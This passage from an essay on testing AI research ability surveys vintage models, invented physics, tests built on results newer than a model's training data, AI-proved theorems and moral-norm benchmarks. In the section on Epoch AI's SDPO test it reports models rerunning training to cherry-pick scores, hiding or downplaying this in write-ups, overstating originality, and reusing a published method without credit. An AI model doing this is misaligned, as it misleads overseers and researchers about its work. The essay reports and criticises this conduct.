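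A better test would have the model rank its own hypotheses before anyone else sees them, and would score only the first few. Mullainathan proposes judging theories by how simple they are, how much they explain, and how accurately they predict. A judge can apply these criteria without comparing the theory to the accepted answer. The criteria might also have favoured some theories that turned out to be wrong, but that risk is fair because the scientists of the time faced it too.

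Researchers can also avoid the problem of old corpora by testing models on invented physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that scoring only final answers can't separate reasoning from recall of familiar problems, and proposes a four-stage test to find where a model's reasoning breaks down. No textbook contains the answer for an imaginary world where, for example, a force falls with the cube of the distance, so even the strongest current models can take the test. The tester still chooses the puzzle and the observations, so hindsight in the prompt remains a problem. Invented laws are also usually variations on known ones, whereas special relativity required physicists to give up an assumption about time that hardly anyone had questioned.

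## Testing frontier models on results newer than their training data

Testers can use today's strongest models with invented physics because no textbook contains the answers. They can also use real research if it is new enough. Every released model has a knowledge cutoff, so testers can use next year's discoveries to test GPT-6 Astra in roughly the same way that they use discoveries from the 1950s to test talkie-1930, and GPT-6 Astra is far more capable. Retrospective forecasting already relies on knowledge cutoffs. A tester can also ask a model to invent a method that researchers published after its cutoff, then compare the model's method with the published one.

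Like a forecasting benchmark, such a test expires once developers train newer models on text that includes the answer.

### Reinventing a published training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a paper published in January 2026. When developers train a model on programming tasks, they usually give it one number per attempt, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A zero doesn't show which line was wrong, but an error message often does. SDPO adds the error message to the model's input, which changes the probabilities the model gives to each token of its failed attempt. It then trains the model to give those corrected probabilities without the message.

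GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU hours, blocked internet access and told it to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the technique, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from older methods. Fable 5's technique achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

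Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the better scores, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. If ten runs of a useless technique vary with a standard deviation of one point, keeping the best one inflates the score by about 1.5 points on average. Both write-ups also overstated the techniques' originality.

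Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It had evidently read about the method, since it searched the provided code for "SDPO", but it didn't credit it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

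A model may therefore score low on the original test because it fails to think of a good method or because it fails to make one work. Giving the same model the paper helps to separate these causes. If Fable 5 can't reproduce SDPO's full gain even with instructions, then 2% understates how close it came to a useful idea, though the reports of recycled methods suggest that it wasn't very close.

### Questions whose answers were still unpublished

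In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not released. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was fitted to. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, time on graphics processors and web access. Those researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

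They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

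Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both spent too little, finishing with more than half of their $3,000 left. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the money too quickly, in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same faults.

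Two rejections are a small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. But the low scores and the similar pattern in the logs make bad luck less likely. The graders may also have been harsher because they knew an AI system had written the papers and because each had already answered the question in a particular way. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to inflate results.

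Both studies are compatible with AI being useful in research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments could have that effect even if people still have to choose the experiments.

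### How quickly these tests expire

SDPO appeared in January 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to April, so SDPO was already too old to test Astra when Epoch AI published its results in October. One of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is now also public, as are the agent's logs, and later models may train on both.

This makes it difficult to measure progress. Astra's higher score combines any improvement in its research ability with its knowledge of the answer, much as the gap between two dated models combines quality with lookahead bias. Epoch AI can replace SDPO with a newer method, but the new task may be easier or harder. Comparing the tasks requires running both on a series of models without knowledge of either answer, which is possible only if the older models remain available. GPT-5.6 Sol's parameters won't contain SDPO unless someone trains it further, so the test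 stays valid for that model as long as OpenAI lets people run it. For a model with downloadable weights, the test stays valid indefinitely.

### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

An open problem in mathematics can be used as a test until someone solves it. Its solution can't be in the training data because nobody has written it down, so the problem meets the first two of the four conditions. Requiring a proof also keeps a model from passing by guessing. A model could guess correctly half the time whether a conjecture is true, but it can't produce a long valid proof by luck.

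Several of the recent proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a proof is a kind of computer program. A small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on *n* variables that can each be true or false. A condition names up to three variables, for example "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the task is to find out whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments can take 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that the time needed in the worst case is exponential.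 More exactly, it held that there is some constant δ > 0 for which every algorithm needs at least

$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had found an algorithm that does better. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day. The notation means that the exponent, divided by *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(δ*n*) for any δ, however small. Anthropic's algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model had found its core on October 16, before OpenAI's announcement, so this was not a copy of the other company's result. Both results have Lean proofs.

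The algorithms have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. This doesn't affect the hypothesis, which concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit. Szeider also checked the formal statement and found it correct, though its bound is weaker than the paper's.

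OpenAI's internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and a four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space. Topologists count two spaces as the same if the points of one can be matched to the points of the other without tearing or gluing. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that every four-dimensional space with certain basic features of the sphere matches it in this sense. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) explains the smooth conjecture, which held that any such space without creases or corners also has a smooth matching with the sphere, meaning one that can be differentiated any number of times in both directions.

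Disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture requires an "exotic" sphere, which matches the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. Mathematicians often show that no smooth matching exists by calculating an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly, and finding that its values differ. OpenAI's six papers do this in two ways, and the Lean proof covers the one that uses equations for monopoles, which were first studied in physics. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the papers also show that infinitely many exotic spheres exist.

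The other route follows an existing research programme. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognised that it uses "lasagna modules", a tool for studying four-dimensional spaces that Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison has started a Lean proof of this route and invited others to use their own AI systems to work on the gaps.

AI has therefore produced new mathematics. The models were trained on the tools and on earlier attempts, but they wrote proofs that did not exist before.

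### Hints, existing answers and unreported failures

Problems described as open sometimes already have a solution that nobody has noticed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions that were already published. An overlooked solution is a real risk with minor problems that few people follow, but it is hardly plausible for the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the Poincaré conjecture, because specialists had cared about both for decades and would have recognised one.

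People can also give a model a useful hint. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes predict infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on it and that Lean checked the result. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Knowing which method to try could have saved the agents much of the search, so the dispute affects how much credit they deserve for the discovery, though not whether the proof is valid.

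Companies also choose which problems to announce. After an OpenAI model solved ten major problems, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried others without success (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Such selection can make a lucky forecaster look skilled, but it doesn't affect whether a checked proof is valid. One success is enough to show that a model can solve an open problem, though readers can't tell from the announcements how often it succeeds.

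The evidence suggests that the models generalize mostly by combining known ideas in new ways. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, the result Mullainathan called conceptual progress, it used tools that mathematicians already had but had apparently not applied to the problem. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In the same article, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Looking for a counterexample to something most experts believe takes some independence from the literature, although a user can supply it by prompting the model for a proof or a disproof.

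### From proofs to theories about the world

The proofs show that models can go beyond recall when a program can check the answer, but a program can't fully check a new physical theory. The proof checker Lean could confirm that Lorentz's formula follows from Einstein's two postulates, but not that the postulates are true. Experiments did not decide between Einstein's theory and Lorentz's in 1905 either, because Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, predicted the same measurements. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory because it explained more with fewer assumptions, a judgement that a proof checker could not have made.

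A checker also makes huge searches practical. In the earlier made-up example, fewer than 2% of the hypotheses a model accepted were right. A proof checker accepts none of the wrong ones, so the result is reliable even if thousands of agents fail for every one that succeeds.

Epoch AI's test falls in between. It had a numerical score, but each measurement required a training run and contained random error. If each run took 50 hours of processor time (a made-up figure), the budget would allow 60 runs. The models had to judge which ideas deserved a proper trial and which gains were noise, and they did this badly. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed in a similar way when they dropped good hypotheses after weak tests. Forming a theory from sparse evidence depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so these failures are more relevant to it than the successes in mathematics are.

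Both studies' results are also already somewhat dated. The studies used models that the public could buy in mid-2026, while the proofs came from stronger internal ones, so the models may account for part of the difference. More recent evidence about AI-written science is still unfavorable, however. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined 135 papers by AI agents and found integrity problems in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. None of the papers met all the criteria that scientists had set.

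The new proofs make part of the Einstein test look easier. With a 1911 cutoff, most of the remaining work is mathematical. A model trained only on text from that time might well manage it, if someone could make it as strong as a model that can settle open questions in geometry.

### What a vintage model could still add

When a model fails to solve an open problem, the problem may have been far too hard for anyone. But people reached special relativity from the evidence available in 1905, so a sufficiently capable vintage model's failure to find it would be informative.

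Historical questions also stay usable, as they do in forecasting. A vintage model could attempt the same question a thousand times, and so could later models with the same cutoff. Researchers could then estimate a success rate, which announcements of solved problems don't provide. They could also move the cutoff year by year to identify the earliest cutoff at which a model can find the answer.

They could even remove particular documents. Suppose a model proposes the two postulates in 3% of its attempts. Researchers could train a second copy without Lorentz's papers and see whether it still succeeds. If the papers made no difference, the second copy would have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row:

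$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.048$$

A hundred failures would be fair evidence that the first model needed Lorentz's work. Running this comparison on OpenAI's internal model would require training another model of that size.

The cutoff could be later than 1904. A large model trained on text up to 2016 would have much more to learn from than talkie did, and its training text would predate the transformer, published in 2017. Testers could give it tasks like the one Epoch AI built around SDPO, using any of the training methods and designs invented in the decade since the cutoff, and reuse those tasks on later models with the same cutoff.

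## Reasoning about unfamiliar norms

Views of right and wrong have changed since 1930, so testers can give a vintage model unfamiliar rules of conduct as well as unfamiliar theories and programs. Such a test could measure any of four abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

| Ability | A question for a model with a 1930 cutoff | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing the norms of its period | Is it right for a married woman to take a paid job if her husband can support her? | What people wrote or told pollsters at the time |
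| Applying a norm it has never met | A new law lets shops use customers' addresses only for the purpose for which they collected them. A grocer took addresses for deliveries and sold the list to a medicine company. Did he break the law? | The wording of the law |
| Judging between norms | Some doctors tell dying patients the truth and others hide it. Which is the better practice, and why? | Nothing that everyone accepts |
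| Anticipating how norms will change | How likely is it that Great Britain will still hang murderers in 1980? | The later record |

A cutoff is most useful for testing whether a model can apply a new norm. General data-protection laws date from the 1970s, so a model with a 1930 cutoff has to work from the wording it is given, and a few misdated pages in its training data would hardly help. Guessing gets a yes-or-no case right half the time, but testers can pair each case with a similar one that has the opposite answer. For example, the grocer might use the list only to warn customers that a delivery will be late. Guessing gets both cases in a pair right a quarter of the time, and gets six pairs all right about once in 4,000 attempts.

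A harder version would use a rule that conflicts with the training text. Many school boards in 1930 dismissed women teachers who married. If a tester states a law against treating workers differently for being married, a model that still approves such a dismissal is repeating the custom instead of applying the rule.

Anticipating changes in norms is a kind of forecasting, so testing it requires many questions and a base rate. When a model voices the norms of its own period, the cutoff keeps later norms out of the answer, but a good answer may only imitate the training text. Judging norms is the hardest task to score. Surveys suggest that most American doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients around 1960 and that most disclosed them by the late 1970s. A tester who marks disclosure as correct is measuring agreement with present norms, which may differ from good judgement.

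### How Chronologic tests a period voice

Nearly all the existing evidence concerns voicing. The most careful test is *Chronologic*, from September 2026, which has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo. *Chronologic* avoids famous books, which modern models may have memorized. In a check for memorization, four modern models tried to fill in obscure names from 16 of the books and got none right in 240 attempts.

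Unlike most benchmarks, this one gives each question a frame that specifies the context from which it should be answered. One question is how central Thomas Macaulay, a British politician who championed English education in India, was to the rise of Western education there. The frame specifies a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, who credited Indians with taking the lead. One wrong answer, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic, so a model can't succeed just by sounding old. When the researchers shuffled the frames among the questions, GPT-5.4's score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which suggests that it had been using the frames.

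In 359 of the questions, the model fills a gap in a passage. In 273, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue. The other 234 questions test factual knowledge, inference and abstention. If the researchers have access to a model's probabilities, they can check whether it assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to several wrong ones. Otherwise, the model answers freely and Claude judges the result.

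For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude compares the free answer with the authentic one, and the answer passes if it is at least as good. For the other 346, Claude compares it with every reference answer, right and wrong, and each time picks the one that better fits the context. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, converts these wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer:

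$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A second formula converts the gap between the model's answer and the average authentic answer into a score from 0 to 1. The researchers set it so that a gap of zero scores 0.90.

One question asks what a US Army engineer in 1861 would have said about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o's answer beat passages from real books of 1864 and 1873 that did not fit the context, but lost to two answers written by other models. Its strength was −1.65, compared with 1.40 and 4.33 for the two authentic answers, and it scored 0.159. The researchers suspect that the phrase "until rifled technology matures further" counted against the answer by suggesting too much confidence about which gun would win.

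### Why the two scores disagree

All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100. A dash means that *Chronologic* gives no figure.

| Model | Likelihood: gaps | Likelihood: writing | Likelihood: knowledge | Free answers: gaps | Free answers: writing | Free answers: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| talkie-1930, chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
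| talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | – | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie leads on likelihood but falls far behind Kimi K3 and Gemini when the models answer freely. This is partly because the two measures cover different models. Likelihood is hard to measure for closed models and for those that reason before answering, so talkie's lead is over its modern twin and several versions of Qwen. Nobody has shown that it would beat Kimi K3 on likelihood.

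The measures also test different things. Many of the authentic answers are so long that their probability depends mostly on style, and a model trained on modern text often assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer that sounds modern. Talkie's twin, which differs mainly in its training text, fills less than half as many of the gaps correctly, so most of talkie's lead on the gaps comes from old text. Fine-tuning Qwen on 119 old books raised its score on the gaps from 8.6% to 36.2%, although the training wasn't meant to remove its modern knowledge. A high likelihood score is therefore evidence that a model has a period voice, but not that it lacks hindsight.

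A model answering freely has to follow the instructions and write coherently on the right subject. Talkie is small and had limited instruction training. A modern reasoning model can also criticise a draft before it answers. When the researchers showed such models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer between 71% and 84% of the time.

Even the best modern models write pastiche. They overuse "thee" and "thou", and their female characters can be exaggeratedly pious. This is a serious problem for anyone studying norms, because it makes the past look more different from the present than it was. Scores on the writing tasks are rising quickly, though, from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026.

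Claude is a modern model, so it may rank answers that fit a modern idea of the 1870s above answers that are truer to the period. The main safeguard is that authentic texts set the standard. The researchers also had people compare 90 pairs of answers. Two readers agreed 66.7% of the time, and readers agreed with the automated ranking 68.9% of the time. Claude therefore seems about as reliable as a person at this task, but the readers were modern too, so the check can't detect a bias they share with Claude.

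### What the abstention questions test

The right answer to 62 questions is "insufficient information". One of them is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna in the context of a 1924 radio textbook, though the antenna did not exist until the 1940s. To answer correctly, a modern model has to identify its knowledge of the antenna as too late for the context, while a vintage model has to flag the term as unfamiliar. Small models often make up an answer instead.

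The same ability matters for norms, because a model that replaces an unfamiliar rule with a familiar one will give confident answers about the wrong rule. *Chronologic* reports no separate score for abstention, only the average for all 234 knowledge questions. A program that answered "insufficient information" every time would get 62 of them right, or about 26%. Both versions of talkie scored below that when answering freely.

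### Models as evidence of past attitudes

Almost no polls on moral questions exist from before the mid-1930s. In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues suggested in an opinion piece that psychologists could question historical models instead. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, they wrote that "responses from these faux individuals can reflect the psychology of past societies". Göttlich and colleagues also hope to extend measures of attitudes to earlier periods. They say models with a strict cutoff reproduce a period's normative judgements more reliably, but their workshop report gives no figures.

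*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct check so far. It turned 12 survey questions, including the one about married women's work, into unfinished sentences and had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each with a verdict and a reason. For example, talkie's completion was that the death penalty for murder is "justifiable" because the crime is so dreadful. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the 12.

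Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie's answer matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that talkie's answers track public opinion. The mismatches are not strong evidence against it either, because Gallup first asked some of these questions as late as the 1960s, and opinion may have changed by then.

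The reasons talkie gives are even weaker evidence. Yakura and colleagues sampled 26 completions for each question and selected one in which the reason made sense and supported the verdict. That suited their purpose of giving people something to read, but it doesn't show how often talkie reasons coherently. On euthanasia and spanking children, its completions fell on both sides. If 60% of completions approve of something, it doesn't follow that 60% of people did, because a prolific author contributes far more to a corpus than someone who wrote one letter.

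It is also unclear which period talkie's answers represent. For *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, published on Res Obscura, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. On one occasion, talkie named James Buchanan as president and said Lincoln was expected to succeed him. When Breen asked 70 copies about themselves, most described themselves as men and a surprising number said they were in London. Breen attributes the chat version's late-Victorian manner partly to the etiquette manuals used in its instruction training. An answer about women's work may therefore mix opinions from a whole century, though a frame like those in *Chronologic* might narrow the period.

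People who could write, publish and have their work preserved are heavily overrepresented in any historical corpus. Nicolas Baumard, one of Varnum's co-authors, concedes that surviving culture reflects "a fraction of humanity" (*AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?*, Science News). Varnum told Scientific American that researchers could weight the answers to correct for this and compare them with other historical records. Evans suggests in *Vintage Large Language Models* that builders could try to correct the bias in the training set and develop their methods by simulating living people, whose conversation we can observe.

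These remedies work only for groups that left some writing. If women wrote a tenth of a corpus, a builder can count each of their texts five times, although the women who published were hardly typical. No weighting will recover the opinions of farm labourers if they wrote none of the corpus. Comparing the model's answers with court records or wills may at least show where the model is wrong.

Breen raises another objection, that a language model has no special access to the inner lives of the people whose writing it learned from. This is a strong objection to asking a model how Lincoln felt about emancipation, but a weaker one to asking what a respectable writer could say in print, because published text is direct evidence of that. *Chronologic* suggests taking advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country and genre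 in the frame, but adds that none of the models tested is good enough for this yet.

Talking to such a model can change what people believe about the past, whether or not its answers are representative. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people predict and discuss either talkie's moral verdicts or GPT-5.5's. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. But the researchers had chosen contested subjects, such as interracial marriage, and participants often asked about race and women's rights, so the answers are a poor basis for conclusions about everyday kindness.

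### Extrapolating moral change

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to model how values change, with the aim of keeping AI systems from entrenching present-day moral mistakes. The researchers further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models. These are not vintage models, because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. Another modern model, Mistral 7B, also cleaned the documents and put older English into modern English.

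In one of their tests, an algorithm receives the moral preferences of each century's model in turn and must produce a model whose values resemble those of later centuries. The simplest approach is to train on the current century's preferences. The alternative is to extrapolate. Suppose *w* is +1 if a century's model prefers the first of two answers to a moral question and −1 if it prefers the second. A straight line through the last two centuries gives

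$$\hat{w}_{n+1} = 2w_n - w_{n-1}$$

If the preference flipped from −1 in one century to +1 in the next, the forecast is +3, and the algorithm gives that answer three times the weight in training. If it was −1 in both centuries, the forecast is −1. This method can extend a change that has begun, but it can't predict the first reversal of a stable norm. Fitting a curve through three centuries has the same limitation if all three agree.

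The highest score, 31.7 out of 45, came from simply following each century without extrapolating. Extrapolating with a straight line scored 31.3, and with a curve 30.1. With a different training method, the curve did better than following, 29.5 against 23.3, but both scores were lower. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that the models gave similar answers on basic moral principles across the centuries. If the models differ little, an algorithm can score well without changing much. Qiu and colleagues also concede that the models may not capture historical values well.

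The deeper problem they identify is that extrapolation can strengthen or weaken existing moral ideas but offers no obvious way to produce new ones. The data-protection rule in the first table is an example. Extrapolating a nineteenth-century trend in attitudes to privacy might lead to stricter rules, but not to the idea that a company needs a new justification for each use of a list of addresses.

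### Later rules remain largely untested

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that systematically gives a vintage model later moral or legal rules and checks whether it can apply them. Levine and colleagues suggest that training on different sources could help researchers understand models' dispositions, but nobody seems to have published a study of talkie's dispositions since.

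The closest thing to a test came informally, when some participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed that talkie's answers supported equality in general but not for particular groups, and challenged the model on this. The inconsistency looks like a failure to apply a norm consistently, but it could also be accurate imitation, since many writers before 1930 praised equality and opposed votes for women. Stating the rule explicitly, including whom it covers, would separate the two explanations.

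Agreement with later norms would be harder to interpret. On two of the 12 questions, talkie and GPT-5.5 did not take opposite sides, and reporting only those two could make talkie look ahead of its time. A model may also repeat a minority view from its corpus. John Stuart Mill argued for the legal equality of women in 1869, so a model trained on text up to 1930 that does the same may be repeating his argument. Testers can deal with both problems by reporting the results for every question and searching the corpus for earlier statements of each view.

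Leakage is harder to rule out, because modern attitudes can reach a model without any modern facts. It can also be unclear whether a text counts as old. Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men around 1785, but it was first printed in 1978, when readers were more receptive. A corpus of old text could include it if filtered by date of composition, but not if filtered by date of printing.

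Instruction tuning with a modern judge could also bias a model toward modern verdicts. *Time Machine Experiments* says in one appendix that its version of talkie is instruction-tuned and in another that it is not, so it is unclear whether this could have affected the results. Luo and colleagues' vocabulary check would reduce this risk but not remove it.

A test of applying rules can avoid most of these problems. Testers could prompt a base model with a few worked cases, so that no modern judge is needed. They could also mix real later laws with invented ones, such as a law that lets a tenant repaint a door only if the neighbours on both sides have already done so. Leakage could help with the real laws but not the invented ones, so it would be an unlikely explanation for the model's success if the model did equally well on both.
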